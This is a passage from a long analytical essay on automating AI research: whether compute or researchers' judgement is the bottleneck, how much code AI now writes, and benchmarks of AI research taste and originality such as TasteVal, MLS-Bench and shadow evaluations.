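The counts are also rough. Someone who didn't bring up compute may still think it matters. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found 7 of those 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and another 10 through recommendations and personal contacts, so people already interested in the subject are probably overrepresented. One author devised the categories alone, so there is no measure of how far a second reader would have agreed.

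Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. The company researchers may be better informed, because they see unreleased models and remember which past objections turned out to be wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have investors to impress. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one told Field and colleagues that talking about such scenarios can make a person look like a crackpot.

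A year earlier, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reported interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important to a project, but their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time. All eight said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. As in the 100-hour project, the most time-consuming work doesn't necessarily determine whether the result is valuable.

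All eight of Owen's participants expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, and they seem to have been right that these tasks would come first. Most were too cautious about the speed. Only two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, and one called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some staff at leading companies delegate all their coding to AI. Three participants had also warned that compute might limit automation, since a laboratory may prefer to use spare chips for experiments rather than for running agents.

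### Chips, salaries and nine-figure pay

If a laboratory spends its research budget well, the last dollar it spends on chips brings as much progress as the last dollar it spends on staff. Otherwise it could gain by moving money from one to the other. If chips take 80% of the budget and staff take the other 20%, 1% more chips costs four times as much as 1% more staff, so it should also bring four times as much progress. Cunningham and colleagues prove the general result that an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage increase in progress from 1% more of that input. For a laboratory that spends well, the bottleneck is therefore the largest item in the budget.

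The figures for OpenAI in 2024 are incomplete. The Information, a technology news site, reported about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, with three times as much again for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into final training runs, the ones that produce a released model. If the other 90% counts as experiments, experimental compute cost about $3.6 billion. Salaries may also understate the cost of staff, who receive much of their pay in shares. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40% of total pay at such companies, which would put the cost of OpenAI's staff at $1.75 billion. The answer depends on which figures one uses:

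| Experimental compute | Cost of staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 59% |
| $3.6 billion | $0.7 billion | 84% |
| $1.0 billion | $1.75 billion | 36% |
| $3.6 billion | $1.75 billion | 67% |

Compute comes out as the bottleneck in three of the four cases. This only weakly supports the view that chips matter most, because the shares reflect what OpenAI's managers believed about their inputs, and they may have been wrong. The argument also assumes that a company can buy as much as it likes at the going price. If it can't get more chips, or can't hire more of the people it wants at any normal salary, its accounts won't fully show the shortage. The staff figure covers everyone from people who think of new architectures to people who keep the cluster running, so it can't show which the company needs more.

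Pay offers in 2025 seemed to show a shortage of people. Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Bloomberg reported in July that Meta had hired Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's AI models, for more than $200 million over several years. According to the New York Times, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years.

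Nobody pays that much for a skill that is easy to find, but it's hard to tell which skill Meta was paying for. Pang had managed a large engineering effort, and Deitke had helped to build open models that work with images as well as text. Either could have been valuable for original ideas, good judgement about experiments, knowing how to run a large project, or attracting other people. A recruit from a rival laboratory also knows what that laboratory tried and what failed, which can save months of work without any new thinking.

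High pay can be a consequence of heavy spending on compute. If a researcher directs $1 billion worth of experiments a year and chooses them well enough to get the same results with 20% less computing, that judgement is worth $200 million a year. With a budget of $1 million, it would be worth $200,000. A company that buys more chips therefore has a reason to pay more for good judgement, even if it has not become any rarer. This favours taste over raw originality as the explanation for high pay, but an engineer who achieved the same saving by making the cluster more efficient would be worth just as much.

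### How long a lead lasts

AI companies' rivals haven't stayed behind for long, as DeepSeek's quick answer to o1 showed. If a company could keep a rare idea to itself, its rivals should stay behind until they found the idea too. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

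A lag of that size doesn't require any difference in ideas. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms add a factor of three, effective compute grows twelvefold. A rival with the same methods and $m$ times less compute should then be behind by

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln m}{\ln 12}.$$

A rival with a quarter of the compute would be nearly seven months behind, and one with half would be just over three. Smaller compute budgets alone could therefore explain both of Epoch AI's figures. The true gap in compute may be larger, in which case the followers have made up some of it by copying the leader's outputs or finding better methods of their own.

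Ideas evidently spread easily once somebody has shown that they work. People interviewed by Field and colleagues said laboratories can't keep secrets for long because of staff changing jobs, espionage and parallel discovery. But first discoveries could still be scarce, since an idea can be hard to find and easy to copy. The short lag is evidence against the idea that one laboratory could keep the decisive insight to itself for years. It also makes it less likely that Meta was paying mainly for particular secrets, which lose their value within months, unless a few months' lead is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to it.

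### Can more thinking replace more compute?

If researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder, then a good supply of ideas matters even when compute is short. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Let $K$ be a laboratory's research compute, $H$ its number of staff, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute. A laboratory that keeps its costs down will choose

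$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $\sigma$ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between compute and labour.

The first estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. At that value, if compute became half as expensive relative to staff, a laboratory would use about six times as much compute per employee.

The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of units of compute, on the theory that a test on a small model may not show what works on a large one. Each such experiment takes more compute as the leading models grow. This version's estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that compute and labour are perfect complements.

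An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper while the leading models become a hundred times larger, so an experiment at full size costs ten times as much. Laboratories respond by spending a larger share of their money on compute. This looks like substitution if we count units of compute, because laboratories are buying far more of something that got cheaper. If we count full-size experiments instead, they are still paying for something that got more expensive, which suggests that they can't manage without it.

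The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments each laboratory could run, but the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. They warn that the second version's estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first version's estimate is fragile too. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

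What is scarce depends mainly on how well small experiments predict large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which is a reason to distrust small tests. But scaling laws already let laboratories forecast some results from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve such forecasts. A better forecasting method would itself be an original idea, and its main benefit would be to save compute. So even a laboratory short of chips might gain most from creativity applied to designing experiments.

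Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. Neither method would show whether the extra people helped by having ideas or by fixing bugs, unless the company also separated researchers from engineers.

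### Eight times as much code

Since 2025 the companies have unintentionally been running something close to this experiment, because AI has made code much easier to produce. By Anthropic's figures, the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for new code at Google early in 2026. Compared with 2021–2024, each contributor at Anthropic merged about 2.5 times as much code in late 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR.

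The Epoch Capabilities Index does not show the sharp acceleration in AI progress that should have occurred if programming had been the main bottleneck. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's trend, which is based on data up to 1 September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is one or two points above that trend. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that AI had fallen "well short" of a sustained doubling in the company's overall pace of progress, and that the speedup was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

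Kwa argues that eight times as much code still implies a large gain for each researcher. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and other work are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements. If nothing but coding gets faster, a researcher's output rises by

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8 \text{ times}.$$

The answer changes little if code and other work are moderate substitutes or complements, because people already decide how much code to write by how much of their time they think it deserves. The answer does change if the two are very strong complements. In the 100-hour project, each result needs a fixed amount of code, so a team with instant implementation would finish 2.5 times as many projects and write 2.5 times as much code, but would have no use for eight times as much. People at Anthropic must therefore be using code to replace some of the thinking,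 for instance by trying more variations, or else writing a lot of code that contributes little.

Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's, because a researcher who gets more done still has to wait for chips. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to $\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$. If compute stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast ($2.8^{0.55} \approx 1.8$). To double the pace, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa says that all of this is a personal opinion and that others at METR disagree.

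The index may be too coarse to detect a speedup of that size. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the score rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). If better algorithms triple effective compute every year, they contribute $6.5 \times \ln 3 \approx 7$ points a year, or about half the trend. Making algorithmic progress 1.8 times as fast would add between 5 and 6 points a year. But most of the growth in code came in 2026, and little of what people learned that summer could have reached a model released in early September. Five months of faster research would have added a little over 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between models. The index would probably have shown a doubling that began in mid-2025, but it might not show one that began in the spring of 2026.

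### Why more code has not brought much faster progress

Delay is probably part of the explanation. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and research has to come first. They also report newer figures from Anthropic, in which the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they should be read with some caution. If delay is the main reason, the index should begin to rise faster in late 2026 or 2027 even if nothing else changes.

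Some of the code may also be much less valuable than the code people used to write. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers' changes were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the gain per researcher falls to about 2. But wordiness can't explain much of the increase from 2.5 to 8 times, because AI was already writing most of the code when that increase began.

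Passing tests does not guarantee quality either. *Notas de investigación*, METR's list of its research notes, reports a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic counts only code it has merged, so it has presumably filtered out much of the worst.

People's own estimates of their productivity gains are lower than the code figures. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of an earlier METR study in which developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Estimates for individual tasks are higher. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven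 staff members working with a coding agent and estimated that they completed those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. But people hand over the tasks that suit the agent, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

A shortage of compute would also produce this pattern. If every idea needs a test on scarce chips, faster programming mostly makes the queue longer. OpenAI still seems to find the extra code worthwhile. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and those chips could have run experiments instead. However, OpenAI didn't publish the starting share, so the current share could still be small.

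A shortage of judgement would look much the same from outside. Researchers who can run five times as many experiments may not have that many worth running, and someone still has to work out what the results mean. Anthropic's remark about engineering execution and research judgement supports this explanation, though it is the company's own description and its method isn't public. One of Owen's participants raised a related worry in 2024, that researchers come to understand a problem by writing the code themselves. If so, handing over the programming could make their judgement worse just when it matters more.

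Progress may also have become harder, as it did in computer chips, so laboratories may now need more code to keep up the old pace. Frontier laboratories had been adding two to three times as many staff a year well before AI wrote most of their code, and they needed that growth, along with more compute, to keep progress roughly steady.

So far the public has mostly seen how much code AI writes, but the companies probably have records that could distinguish between these explanations. If compute is the limit, experiments that are ready to run should be waiting longer for chips. If judgement is the limit, chips should be busy while the share of experiments that lead to an improvement falls. If the code is of low value, much of it should go unused or need replacing soon after it is merged. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and how they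 divide compute between uses, and that governments set up confidential ways to report some of this.

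## Which parts of research can AI systems now do?

Anthropic's account of a speedup in engineering but not in judgement leaves open how much judgement AI systems have. Outside researchers have begun to test this. In some tests a model chooses experiments on a fixed problem, while in others it predicts results, proposes ideas or takes a whole project from question to paper. The tests used models of very different ages, which explains some of the apparent conflicts between their results.

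### Choosing the next experiment

TasteVal, a benchmark from October 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to measure experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to keep coding skill out of the result. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words, reads a report of the results and decides what to try next. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. It is instructed to make no research decisions, and it sends back any description that leaves out something important.

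The benchmark has 8 tasks, such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task they had not used. In that task, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the trained model's average loss across the nine languages, weighted equally, though the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. A good Researcher might test how many times to repeat the Zulu text, or how strictly to filter the Chinese.

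Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, usually with six attempts per task. They recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same budget and the same Coder, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard for that task.

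The compute multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's GPU hours to reach the score}}{\text{model's GPU hours to reach the score}}.$$

Suppose the model takes 20 hours to pass the score that the best expert reaches in the full 40. The model's multiplier is then 40/20 = 2. If the model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn measured models far from the human level by comparing them with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and converting the result.

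| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

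Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies wholly above 1. The intervals are wide because there are few tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task for every model barely changes Opus 5.5's result.

The last column measures the quality of the final result, with a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the best expert's at 1. On this measure, Opus 5.5 beat the expert by only 14%. A small lead in final score is compatible with a large compute multiplier because scores rise quickly at first and slowly later. If an expert takes 17 hours to get nearly all the way and another 23 to finish, a model that is slightly better throughout can save most of those 23 hours. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the final score has doubled only every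 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. A forecaster's conclusions will depend heavily on which of these trends they extend.

The comparison favors the humans in some ways, since it sets the best of several experts against a model's average run. An expert's attempt also cost more, at about $9,100, mostly in salary, compared with about $280 for an Opus 5.5 run. But the tasks suit the models because they fit on one chip and give a quick, reliable score, while much frontier research does neither.

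The experts also had a better basis for telling real gains from luck, an advantage that the multiplier doesn't measure. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best experts began by measuring how much the score changed when they repeated a run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### When nobody shows the model the score

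Researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how to compute it. With the score hidden, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both roughly halved, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could see the score, so the lower figures understate how well the models would do against people under equal conditions.

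In nearly every run, the model responded by building its own test. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score badly. Deciding what counts as a good answer is a small part of problem formulation, and the newer model did it better. But TasteVal fixes the question in advance, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide which problem is worth 40 hours.

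### Looking for inventions

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models' solutions were original. They had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. A tuned solution follows an existing recipe, a composed one combines published parts, a modified one changes the structure of a part, and an invented one contains a part that doesn't exist in the literature. Fable 5.0 found no inventions in the submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including failed ones.

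Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented. This result is therefore weaker evidence that AI lacks originality than it first appears.

Finding no inventions in only about two dozen human submissions is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from zero to about 12% for the experts. For the models, with 540 submissions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.6%. The TasteVal results are therefore compatible with people inventing things twenty times as often as models on such tasks, or no more often. TasteVal also gave little reason to invent, because an expert with 40 hours and a visible score will usually do better by combining methods that already work. A single AI system assigned all the labels, so they depend on how that system distinguishes a modification from an invention.

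The models' submissions became less routine as they got better. Most submissions with less than half the experts' efficiency were tuned, while most of those above that level were composed. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Predicting results and ranking ideas

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the score of each of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given its description and the earlier results from the same run. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier experiments, so missing by 0.01 when scores had been moving by 0.02 counted as an error of 0.5. Guessing that nothing would change gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. The best models have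 closed about half of the gap between those two figures.

In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested models on a simpler task, predicting which of two ideas from published papers did better in experiments. Standard models such as o3 did no better than chance, but a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 such pairs and given a tool for finding related papers got 77% right. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, it got 64% right, against 49% for human experts. Models can evidently learn to judge ideas from enough recorded outcomes. The experts' result also suggests that people may judge ideas less reliably than they think, at least when they judge from a short description of an idea outside their own project.

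Other tests use citations as the outcome. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to rank 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they had gathered citations, all three did badly. The researchers did not measure how well people would have done. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong et al., 2026) also had models rank finished papers. Such rankings are a poor guide to choosing a project, because authors write up their ideas after learning what worked, and citations partly reflect fashion and the authors' fame. A model could also learn to predict citations very well by preferring whatever is already popular.

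AI judges also have trouble evaluating individual proposals. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI judges disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound. A laboratory therefore can't yet rely on such judges to pick the few good ideas out of thousands.

### Proposing research

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran the first large comparison of research ideas from people and from AI. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing which came from AI. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers', though perhaps a little less feasible.

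In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's early lead disappeared. An idea can evidently look original on paper because it ignores the reasons nobody has done it. The models in these studies are now two years old, so the result is better evidence about how to test ideas than about what current models can do.

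Zhong and colleagues instead compared AI proposals with what researchers later did. They gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and looked for matches among papers from 2026. They measured overlap in references by dividing the number of works that two documents both cite by the number that either cites, so two papers with 20 references each and 5 in common score 5/35, or 14%. When human papers were compared with each other, their closest matches scored about 16–21%. The proposals reached only about 26% of that human level for references, and 18% of the human level for ideas. The agents found the problems that people were working on much more often than the methods people used.

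Matching human papers is an odd test of originality, since a truly new idea would match none of them. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals lagged furthest in their expected chance of success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked. But average scores are a poor guide to the rare exceptions that matter most. The human authors also had an advantage because they could read papers from early 2026 while they worked, and some of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

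Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, tried to locate the weakness more exactly. They took 152 papers chosen for talks at a leading machine-learning conference and gave an agent the material that the authors had at three points in the project. The agent then had to produce the next step. A score of 1 would mean that it had recovered every decision on a checklist drawn from the real paper:

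| The agent received | It had to produce | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference papers and a broad topic | A research idea | 0.29 (best idea), 0.15 (average) |
| The idea | A plan for the experiments | 0.36 |
| The plan and the results | The paper | 0.65 |

Even in its best idea for each paper, the agent fully recovered only 12% of the checklist items about the method, compared with 42% of those about the problem. It scored highest on empirical studies (0.49) and lowest on papers that introduced a new benchmark (0.18), where the contribution was largely deciding what to measure.

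Si and colleagues also found that 78.4% of the agent's ideas combined elements of the papers it had received. In a sample of 20 checked by hand, 17 of the agent's ideas did this and none of the human ideas did. The task encouraged this difference, because it gave the agent a set of papers and asked for an idea. The human authors probably chose many of those references after they had the idea, to explain it. The sample also came from some of the year's most admired papers, so it may not represent human research in general. In TasteVal, 72% of the experts' own solutions were combinations.

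No human researchers attempted the reconstruction, so nobody knows what a good score would be. Two capable people with the same reading list would also propose different projects. The main agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Si and colleagues chose because its training ended before the papers appeared. Any fair test that uses published work is limited to models trained before that work appeared.

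### Improving one part of a method

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks that fall between choosing experiments and doing a whole project. In each task, an agent must invent a better version of one component, such as a loss function or an optimizer. The agent sees the code for at least three human methods, including the best one that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. It can't change the test or enlarge the model, and its method has to work in several settings.

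On each measurement, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The strongest human method for each task averages 42.6 rather than 50 because different methods do best in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after up to three tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 34.9 and GPT-5.4 reached 27.8. At least one agent beat the human average in four of the 12 areas, including robotics and optimization.

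This is a harder comparison than TasteVal's. TasteVal compared models with a single expert who had 40 hours, while this one compares an agent given three tests with the best result of a whole field, often reached after years of work. The models were also weaker. Opus 4.6 has a multiplier of 0.40 on TasteVal, so its failure to beat the best published methods is unsurprising. No comparable result exists for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

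On five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues let agents divide their computing budget between many small trials instead of two full-size runs. Only GPT-5.4 improved. The other four models did worse, although a good experimenter should benefit from this option. Giving agents web search or the reasoning behind the human methods brought modest gains, no larger than those from ordinary trial and error. Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined methods they had seen and presented the result as new. New mechanisms were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should work.

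### From question to paper

Some companies have tested automated researchers by submitting their papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called the AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop, and the company Intology reported that a conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi into the main programme. Acceptance is weak evidence, however. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that when a leading conference had two committees review the same papers, the second would have rejected about half of those the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of being accepted by luck, 20 submissions would have an 88% chance of producing at least one acceptance.

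Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call shadow evaluations, in which they gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing for experiments. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work. They knew that an AI had written it, but they could judge the details because they had spent months on the same question.

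Both rejected the result, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the engineering went well. The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Both reviewers also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, and one gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality. The problems began when those hypotheses produced bad results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and concluded that no such method could work, even though it had 110 hours left. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

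The agents also had plenty of warning. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the first plan fails midway through a project, a researcher has to judge whether the idea was wrong or only the test of it, and the agents did this badly.

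Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in about two days. It used a real dataset, where the earlier agent had relied on artificial changes, but its paper again made no new contribution. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark in which scientists propose a follow-up to an existing paper and define what it must achieve. Agents readily produced work that looked like a follow-up paper, but none met the scientists' standard.

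Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They disagree about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of a first approach. The results are also limited to the models tested. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that a test run once shows only how the models of that time performed, and that only repeated tests can show progress. TasteVal gives Opus 4.8 a multiplier of 0.84 and Opus 5.5 one of 2.30, a gap equal to less than half a year of progress at the recent rate. TasteVal never requires anybody to abandon a question, so it can't show whether better experimental taste would also have made the agent start again.

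### What the laboratories report

AI systems look more capable in the laboratories' own figures than in these tests, partly because the two measure different things. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 counts work that Claude "leads" under high-level supervision. A task can meet that definition even if a person chose the question and will decide how to use the answer.

The share of research that AI leads also depends on whether one counts tasks or the work they take. As an invented example, suppose AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those takes a tenth as much work as each of the others. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work.

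OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. In July, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page technical report on those models doesn't mention this contribution.

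The same system can do an intern's well-defined tasks and still fail to answer an open question. OpenAI's definition of an intern covers roughly the part of research that Opus 4.8 did well for Kirgis and colleagues, and leaves the choice of problems to people. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Mathematics

The best evidence that AI can originate something comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers a program can check. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version in September 2026. This shows great skill, but on problems that people had already solved.

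OpenAI went further in October 2026 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which released 722 manuscripts by a model that is not yet public. The Next Web reported that they include a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, has no zeros. They also reportedly include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for a class of shapes called CM abelian varieties. OpenAI used the same model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

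If even a few of these results are correct and new, AI systems can do more than repeat what people already know. A new proof counts as research novelty even if every ingredient is old. It may also need the kind of leap that nobody saw in TasteVal, since the obvious combination of known techniques probably won't solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. Proofs are easy to check, which may explain why AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in ordinary research, but this doesn't make them less original.

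These problems came from people. William Hodge presented his conjecture in 1950, and mathematicians have studied the zeros of the zeta function since the nineteenth century. In Getzels's terms they are presented problems, although the method was unknown. Somebody had already decided that they mattered and what would count as an answer. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' projects could not make such decisions for themselves once their first plans failed.

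Many of the 722 manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This check is much stronger than a reviewer's opinion, but it only establishes that the proof follows from the definitions in the file. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that nobody has proved it before. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Even expert mathematicians make errors. Epoch AI's corrected version of FrontierMath fixed them in 42% of the problems.

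Computers have also been used to pose mathematical questions for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that generated conjectures about networks of points and lines, and Fan Chung proved one of them in 1988. Producing conjectures was easy, but Fajtlowicz had to put much of his effort into rules for discarding the ones that were true but dull.

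## What follows if engineering becomes cheap before originality does?

Outside mathematics, AI systems have so far shown much more skill at engineering and choosing experiments than at inventing new methods. If that gap lasts for several years, they might use up the improvements within their reach, and the pace of progress would again depend on human ideas. Alternatively, their skill at choosing experiments might keep making every chip more productive, so that AI progress speeds itself up even while originality lags. Economists and forecasters have built models of both possibilities.

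### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. Agents pick faster for the same money but reach only the apples below a certain height. An improvement counts as low if an agent can find it, however easy or hard that would be for a person.

Let $\lambda$ be the share of improvements within the agents' reach. Let $x_H$ and $x_A$ be the amounts spent on people and on agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ the rates at which that spending finds improvements. The share still undiscovered is then

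$$\text{remaining} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}.$$

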